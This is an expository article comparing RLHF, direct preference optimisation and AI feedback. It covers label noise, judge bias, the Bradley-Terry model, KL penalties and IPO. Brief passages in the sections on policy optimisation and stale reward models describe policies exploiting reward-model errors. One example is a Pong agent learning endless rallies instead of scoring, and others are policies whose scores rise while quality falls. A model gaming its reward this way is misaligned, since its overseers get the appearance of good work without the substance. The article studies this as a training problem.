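# RLHF, direct preference optimisation and AI feedback compared: label quality, judge bias and what each method inherits from its preference data

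## Preference labels and the three ways of training on them

Preference training is the stage of a language model's training in which it learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. Three methods are well known. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model on people's choices. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts the language model towards the kind that scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another language model instead of people to make the choices.

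Preference training comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a model only to continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", the model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). SFT teaches the model to answer by training it to imitate example responses, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Preference training is meant to reduce these problems.

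Since late 2024, many developers have added a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on these later stages, places it after preference training and credits the preference stage with making chat assistants helpful and polite. Lambert says most of the current innovation is in verifiable rewards. These rewards work only for what a program can check, which includes sums but not tone. For that reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat them as a complement to preference training. Frontier developers still pay for human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

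### What one label records

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, replied with a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's response.

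That preference label consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice, without the reason for the choice. Zuma had resigned in 2018, so the person may have chosen GPT-4's response because it gave the correct name. But that response is also longer, comes in full sentences and includes a caution, so the label fits a preference for longer or more cautious responses just as well as a preference for correct ones. Only other labels can distinguish these explanations, and only if they include pairs in which the correct response is the shorter or blunter one.

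The choice is also relative, so the chosen response need not be correct, as Lambert points out. Both responses may be wrong, and the label then records which was less wrong, clearer or safer.

Although preference labels carry little information, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. One alternative is to have people write example answers, as for SFT, but good answers are expensive, and for qualities such as politeness or creativity there is no single correct response.

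The other alternative is to ask for a score. Scores appear to give more information than comparisons, but one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than scores, but says that labels become noisy and expensive when the two responses are too alike. In practice, projects mix the two formats. In Anthropic's early work, people marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which response they preferred. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgements, started with scores that were later converted into pairs. A simple way to do this is to match the highest-scored response to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-scored one. In both cases, the training data no longer show whether a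 preference was slight or overwhelming.

### The policy and the KL penalty

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and training shifts probability from some responses to others. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the model after SFT, and is used to measure how far training has moved the policy.

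A reward is a number that stands for the quality of a response, and any reward fitted to a limited set of labels will be wrong somewhere. A policy trained only to maximise it can drift far from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The usual objective is therefore to maximise the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's. A weight called beta sets the size of the penalty, and a larger beta keeps the policy closer to where it started.

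Suppose the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the reference policy gives it. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with beta at 0.1 the penalty on that response is about 0.23. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, its reward must be about 0.23 higher than that of a response to the same prompt whose probability has not changed.

### From choices to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

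Labels are choices and rewards are numbers, so something has to connect them. Nearly all the work on preference training uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. For a prompt *x* and two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ with rewards *r*, the probability that someone prefers *y*₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

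The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. If people prefer one response 80 times in 100, the odds are 4 to 1, and the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At 90 times in 100, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, about 2.20.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to every response's reward changes no probability, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Adding a different constant for each prompt also changes nothing, because the labels only compare responses to the same prompt. They therefore don't determine whether a good answer about cooking deserves a higher reward than a good answer about tax.

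The formula also commits its user to predictions. If response A beats B 80 times in 100 and B beats C 80 times in 100, the two leads add up to ln 16, and A should beat C about 94 times in 100. Real labels can contradict that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what has to hold:

- a single reward decides every preference, with no separate dimensions of quality;
- the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards;
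- preferences never run in a circle;
- labels are independent of one another, with no effect of who gave them.

The guide adds that real data often break these conditions. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), circular preferences arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, answer B might be a little longer and more accurate than A, and C a little longer and more accurate than B. Someone comparing A with B, or B with C, cannot see the small gain in accuracy and picks the shorter answer. Between A and C the gain is plain, so they pick C. No set of three rewards reproduces those choices. If each choice appears equally often, the formula fits best when all three answers get the same reward, which implies no preference even though the person had a clear one in each comparison.

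Preference labels also lack independence for more ordinary reasons. One person may label hundreds of pairs in a sitting, so their habits or slipping standards can affect the whole batch. Preferences also change over time, so the scale itself may change.

Disagreement between people is the harder problem. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 choices favoured one response, everyone might mildly prefer that response. Or 80 people might always choose it and 20 always choose the other, because they want something different from an assistant. The formula returns 1.39 in both cases, and more pairwise labels of this kind would not distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among labellers, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

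The formula is still used despite these problems. It gives a loss that is easy to optimise, in effect a logistic regression on reward differences, and Lambert judges the formula a useful approximation that often works well. That seems fair if the rewards are read as a rough ranking of responses to the same prompt. It is less safe to read them as a measurement of quality, or as what any particular group of people wants. DPO makes the same assumptions even though it drops the reward model, because its derivation starts from the same formula and the same KL-penalised objective.

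### Who gives the labels and how training uses them

RLHF, RLAIF and DPO involve two separate choices, which are who labels the preferences and how the model is trained on them. RLHF uses human labels and trains with reinforcement learning. RLAIF keeps that procedure but uses AI labels. DPO is only a training procedure and can use labels from either source. Two label sources and two training procedures give four possible combinations.

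| | Labels train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning | Labels train the policy directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels from people** | RLHF: InstructGPT, Llama 2 | DPO on human-labelled data such as Anthropic's hh-rlhf |
| **Labels from AI** | RLAIF: Constitutional AI | DPO on AI-labelled data: Tülu 3, SmolLM 3, Olmo 3 |

InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, set the pattern for RLHF: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, from the same year, Anthropic had a language model choose between responses according to written principles, but otherwise followed the same steps. Some recipes, such as the one for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, combine human preference data with AI feedback.

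The bottom right cell, DPO on AI labels, is the most common combination. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain AI preferences, typically with a strong model picking the winner among other models' outputs. He advises most practitioners to start there. Cost explains much of this. Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a group that cannot afford labellers often lacks the infrastructure for reinforcement learning too. AI labels and DPO therefore tend to be used together, which makes many comparisons hard to interpret. If a model trained by RLHF on human labels differs from one trained by DPO on AI labels, the difference could come from the labels or from the training method.

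"Labels from AI" also covers several methods. For SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. These labels are based on the assumption that the larger model writes better, so no judge has to read the pairs. Developers can also use a program to pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

One variant of RLAIF uses no stored preference labels. Instead, a language model acts as a judge in place of a reward model, scoring each new response as the policy trains, and reinforcement learning uses the score immediately. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include exactly five artifacts, which can be checked by counting, and language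 that stimulates curiosity, which the judge has to assess subjectively.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took this route. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual reward models, which need extensive human annotation, with a judge that scores responses against rubrics. The policy itself is the judge, and DeepSeek trains it to write and judge responses together, using only a small set of human annotations. The company describes the scoring as highly robust. But the judge is not independent of the model it scores, so it may miss faults that it also missed when writing.

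### Random error and shared bias

Preference labels can contain random errors and shared biases. Random errors fall in either direction, and happen when a tired person clicks the wrong button or when two responses are so close that the choice is nearly arbitrary. A shared bias pushes many labels the same way. For example, most labellers, or one judge applied to the whole dataset, may favour the longer response whatever it contains.

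Labelling the same comparison several times and taking the majority reduces random error. If each label is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the rest, a majority of three labels is wrong about 22% of the time, a majority of eleven about 8%, and a majority of twenty-five less than 2%. Repeated labelling doesn't correct a consistent bias, because a judge that always prefers the longer response will choose it every time.

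More data reduces random error in the labels, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but no amount of data removes a bias that the labellers share. The model learns that bias as if it were another human preference.

The noise rate, written epsilon, is the share of labels that are wrong, so it depends on the standard used to judge them. If the standard is the majority's choice, an 80–20 split contains 20% wrong labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, those same labels are evidence of how close the two responses are, and without them the gap between the responses' rewards would have no upper limit.

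Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are the reverse. On this view, human data are hard to clean but reliable afterwards, while AI data are easy to start with but can have unintended systematic side effects. This practitioner's summary oversimplifies both kinds of label. People who share a culture or a set of instructions can also share a bias, and Lambert himself cites studies that found language models to be inconsistent evaluators.

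## Training with a reward model and reinforcement learning

The two-stage method trains a reward model on the preference labels, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores rather than on the labels themselves. A wrong label can therefore affect the policy only by changing the reward model, and how much it changes that model depends on the other labels.

Researchers first used the method on video games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted a reward to people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. About 900 choices, made in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human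 feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion.

### Sampling responses and collecting labels

In the sampling step, one or more models generate several responses to each prompt for people to compare. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their responses from SFT models and a few from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the starting policy and several baselines with summaries written by Reddit users. Nothing has been labelled yet, so this step can't introduce label errors. It does limit what a reward model can learn from the labels, because people can't mark down a fault that never appears in the responses.

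Labellers then compare the responses. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Ranking is faster than judging each pair separately, but one mistake can make several pairs wrong. A labeller who misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last creates eight wrong pairs. Pairs from one ranking also overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

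Labelling instructions can also produce wrong labels. The InstructGPT team asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Some training labels may therefore have been wrong by the evaluation's standard, even if every labeller followed the instructions. These errors all favour compliance, so they are a bias shared across labellers.

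### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. Labelled pairs go in, and what comes out is a model that can score any response to any prompt. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

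Minimising the average loss makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 higher, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower.

When the reward model correctly ranks a pair with a gap of 3 between the two rewards, a wrong label produces a loss of 3.05. The size of the loss gradient with respect to that gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the label. This is about 0.95 for a wrong label and 0.05 for a right one, so one wrong label offsets about twenty right ones.

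Random labelling errors shrink the gaps between fitted rewards. Suppose that labellers who made no mistakes would prefer one response 90 times in 100. If one label in eight flips at random, only 80 in 100 favour that response, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.39. With enough labels, the responses are still ranked correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

Christiano and colleagues assumed in their formula that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. No choice then has a probability below 5%, and a label that contradicts a very large gap in reward has almost no effect on the learned rewards.

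A reward model can also correct isolated labelling errors without any such allowance. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version as a logistic regression on features that the language model computes for every response (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). If each response had its own freely adjustable reward, a single wrong label would determine the ranking of its pair. With shared features, the ranking depends on weights that thousands of other pairs also help to set. Suppose one labeller picks an answer with an invented citation, while hundreds of other labels favour real ones. The wrong label barely changes the weights, so the fitted model may rank that pair correctly despite its label, and the policy then trains on the corrected ranking.

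A reward model can average out errors in its preference labels only if it does not memorise them, which a large network can easily do. Lambert reports that reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data. The errors must also be random. If labellers share a preference for longer responses, length helps predict the labels, and the model learns to score longer responses higher.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how far a reward model depends on particular labellers by splitting the labellers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers, against 72.4% for those whose choices were in the training data. Since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, the model seems to have learned mostly the preferences they shared, including any shared bias.

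The reward model can also add its own errors. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

Reward model accuracy improves only slowly with more labels. In the summarisation work, doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. In Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), accuracy was still improving at the largest amount of data tried.

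### The ideal policy and the 80-in-100 example

The scores now become the target for the policy. Written out, the KL-penalised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. It has an exact solution:

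$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the ideal policy, the probability of a response is its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/beta), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes, takes one step. For each prompt, the objective equals

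$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The policy does not affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and people prefer the better one 80% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln 4, so the ideal policy produces the better response with odds of 4^(1/beta) to 1. With beta at 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and the policy gives the better response 80% of the time, as often as people preferred it. With beta at 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. The table adds a smaller beta and a weaker preference.

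| Beta | Share of the better response if people prefer it 60 times in 100 | Share if people prefer it 80 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% |

With beta below 1, the policy's behaviour is more one-sided than the labels were, even if every label is right and the reward model fits them perfectly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1. At the bottom of that range, even a 60–40 preference turns into near certainty. Without any penalty, the ideal policy always gives the response with the highest reward, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls "preference collapse".

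The numbers apply if the rewards keep the scale of the Bradley-Terry model. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Some projects rescale their rewards before reinforcement learning, which makes their values of beta hard to compare.

Whether sharpening does harm depends on why the labels were split. If the 20 labels for the other response were mistakes, sharpening works like a majority vote and removes them. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagreed 37% of the time on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, and that much of this may be random noise. But if 20 people in 100 really want a different kind of answer, the policy almost never gives it to them. Sharpening also reduces harmless variety. If labellers slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the policy almost never uses the other.

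As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues also gave separate weights to two effects of the KL penalty: keeping the policy close to the reference policy and keeping its responses varied. In theory, the right setting makes the policy's responses match the split in the labels. In their experiments, quality fell before they reached that setting and an intermediate one worked best, possibly because some sharpening removed label noise.

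### Optimising the policy

Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of twenty tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by trial and error. It takes the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts, and produces the trained policy. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this stage, without any human labels.

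The simplest algorithm is REINFORCE, which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty on that response.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually scores.
4. An update makes the response more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

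In symbols, with R for the score after the KL penalty and b for the baseline, the update follows the average of

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where the gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ to make response *y* more likely.

One common baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four responses, which score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The baseline is 0.67 for the best response and 1.33 for the worst, so subtracting it from their scores gives +1.33 and −1.33. The two middle responses get exactly zero and cause no change to the policy. The reward model can score all four even if they are unlike anything a labeller has seen.

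Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which extends this scheme in two ways. First, it takes several update steps from one batch of responses, and keeps these steps safe by limiting how much the policy can gain from changing a token's probability. Once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, moving further in the rewarded direction brings no benefit. Second, PPO trains a value model, which estimates the expected reward at each token and acts as a more precise baseline. Lambert notes that this brings the number of large models to four: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. PPO's limit applies only to the latest batch, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy, which the KL penalty discourages.

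The reinforcement learning stage selects for the reward model's errors, though it adds no label errors. The updates favour responses that score well, and a response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the labelled pairs and still be badly wrong on the responses that optimisation leads to. With enough optimisation, the policy gets worse by human judgement while its score keeps rising.

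### Why the reward model goes stale

The reward model learns from responses that earlier models wrote, but it has to score the ones the policy writes now, which can be very different. In the closed-form solution with beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of ln 4, equivalent to an 80–20 preference, multiplies a response's odds by about a million. A style of answer that the SFT model produced once in a million times could then become as common as its ordinary answers. The InstructGPT labellers probably never saw such a style, since they ranked at most nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 300,000 in all. The reward model still scores these answers by extrapolating from the responses it was trained on.

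When Christiano and colleagues collected labels for the video game Pong only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

New labels on the current policy's responses bring the reward model up to date. If the policy has found a style that the reward model overrates, labellers can compare it with alternatives and reject it. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on everything collected so far, and Meta collected labels for Llama 2 every week. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training.

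In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added new labels for 1,000 instructions. The gap between the trained reward model and the simulated labeller's standard generally narrowed, but for most variants the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early mistakes.

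In that experiment, the labels came from the same model that defined what counted as good, so they could not be biased relative to that standard. Human labels can be biased, and labellers who favour confident answers, whether right or wrong, will favour them again in every new round of labelling.

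## Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same ideal policy as the two-stage method, but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to write the reward in terms of the policy, so that the policy can be fitted directly to the preference labels. Training needs only two large models in memory, the policy and the reference policy, instead of PPO's four (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). A wrong label also acts on the policy directly, without a reward model in between that might have averaged it out.

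### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy π* given earlier, which leads from a reward to a policy. DPO uses it in the other direction. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

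Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels in the difference between their rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Writing ρ for the log-ratio that remains, the model becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_2)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the probability of a label, written without a reward. The final step replaces the unknown ideal policy with the policy in training, π_θ, and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

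$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with the implicit reward, r̂, in place of the reward. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, a beta of 0.1 gives implicit rewards of +0.07 and −0.07. The margin is then 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

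Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every reward function can be written in this form after adding a constant for each prompt. These constants change neither the labels' probabilities nor the ideal policy, so the form does not limit which preferences or ideal policies can be represented.

### The 80-in-100 example again

Suppose again that 80 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, and that the reference policy produces the two equally often. If *m* is the margin in favour of A, the average loss over the 100 labels is

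$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the average loss is σ(*m*) − 0.8, so the loss is smallest where σ(*m*) is 0.8, at a margin of ln 4, or 1.39. The average loss is 0.50 there, compared with 0.69 at a margin of zero. It rises to 0.65 at a margin of 3 because the loss on the 20 dissenting labels grows with the margin.

A margin of ln 4 means beta times the log of the policy's odds equals ln 4, so the odds are 4^(1/beta) to 1. The two-stage method's ideal policy has the same odds, so DPO sharpens preferences just as much.

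In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that the loss is smallest when every margin equals the log-odds of people's choices. One set of implicit rewards cannot always produce those margins. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time. These preferences give a consistent order, but under the Bradley-Terry model the first two rates imply that people prefer A to C 94% of the time. With equally many labels for each pair, the best fit predicts about 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 87% for A over C. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error.

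The two-stage method makes the same error. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method and DPO have the same optimum even when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this equivalence also requires the policy's network to be able to express those rewards.

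### How the loss weights a pair

The gradient shows what a single pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term moves the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The σ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases the more strongly the implicit reward favours the rejected response. The reward model's loss weights pairs in the same way, with a weight of 0.05 for a margin of 3 in the label's favour, 0.5 for a margin of zero and 0.95 for a margin of 3 against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

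"Wrongly ordered" here refers to changes since the start of training. Suppose the reference policy produces the rejected response 100 times as often as the chosen one, and training cuts that ratio to 10. The margin is now positive and the weight is below 0.5, although the policy still produces the rejected response more often.

### What a mislabelled pair does

The weight directs training towards pairs that the policy has not yet learned, and a mislabelled pair looks just like one of these. If the policy favours real citations over invented ones by a margin of 3, a pair mislabelled in favour of an invented citation gets about twenty times the weight of a correctly labelled pair and trains the policy in the opposite direction.

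The weight on a mislabelled pair stays above 0.5 as long as the policy ranks the two responses opposite to the label. It falls below 0.5 only when training on that pair or others reverses the ranking, by which point the policy has learned the mistake. The loss weights difficult pairs with correct labels in the same way.

Early in training, wrong labels get only slightly more weight than correct ones. With beta at 0.1, a tenfold shift in the odds produces a margin of only 0.23, which gives a correct label a weight of 0.44 and a wrong one 0.56. Wrong labels therefore influence training roughly in proportion to their number. Stopping early limits the damage they do, while extra passes over the data increase it.

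In the two-stage method, the policy trains on the reward model's ranking, which may be right even when a label is wrong, whereas DPO updates the policy directly on the wrong label. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model smooths out noisy labels, while DPO is highly sensitive to them. That may overstate the contrast, because DPO's policy also shares its parameters across pairs, so hundreds of correct labels can keep one mistake from changing the ranking.

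### Margins without a limit

In the 80-in-100 example, the 20 dissenting labels kept the margin finite. Preference datasets often have only one label for each pair, so there are no dissenting labels. The loss for a single label is 0.00005 at a margin of 10 and keeps falling as the margin grows, without ever reaching a minimum. Training on that pair alone pushes the probability of the rejected response towards zero.

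Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty cannot prevent this, because the best policy never produces the rejected response, however large beta is. This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time. A single labeller's choice is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it pushes the policy without limit towards B.

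In principle, a reward model fitted to single labels has the same problem, since its best-fitting rewards are also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage method works better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though early stopping can partly replace it.

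Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which changes what the policy maximises. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss for a labelled pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

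Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives every pair the same finite target for the difference in log-ratios between the chosen and rejected responses. With beta at 0.1, the target is 5, so training on a single label multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 148 and no more. If 80 of 100 labels favour A over B, the targets of 5 and −5 average to 3. If A and B were equally likely before training, the policy then produces A about 95% of the time, compared with 99.9999% under DPO.

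Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on toy problems with three or four responses and no language model. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO's policy ended up producing only that response at every beta they tried. IPO's policy stayed near the reference policy when beta was large. In another test, response 1 won 99% of its comparisons with response 2 but only 25% of those with responses 3 and 4, while response 4 won 75% of its comparisons with each of the others. With beta at 0.1, DPO favoured response 1 because of its 99% win rate against response 2, and IPO favoured response 4. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how much the problem matters in a language model, where many pairs share parameters and training usually stops long before the loss reaches its limit.

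IPO's fixed target has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that the loss pushes too hard on pairs with a slight difference and too little on pairs with a large one. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the policy can reach the target exactly and still favour that response. The target also limits how far one wrong label can move the policy, but the gradient of a squared error grows with the distance from the target, so the strength of the push has no upper limit.

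### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's other failure is that it can make both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, because the loss depends on the margin between them. Suppose the policy gives each response a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls because the chosen response is now fifty times as likely as the rejected one, but 14.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses.

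The loss does not determine where that probability goes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which are compared in the data. Any policy with the right probability ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO has the same gap, because its loss also controls only the ratio. In the two-stage method, the reward model gives the third response a score, though not always an accurate one, and the KL penalty applies whenever the policy produces that response.

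Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to answer with a single token that agreed or disagreed. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens. The largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs for each pair, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 depending on the model and the pair.

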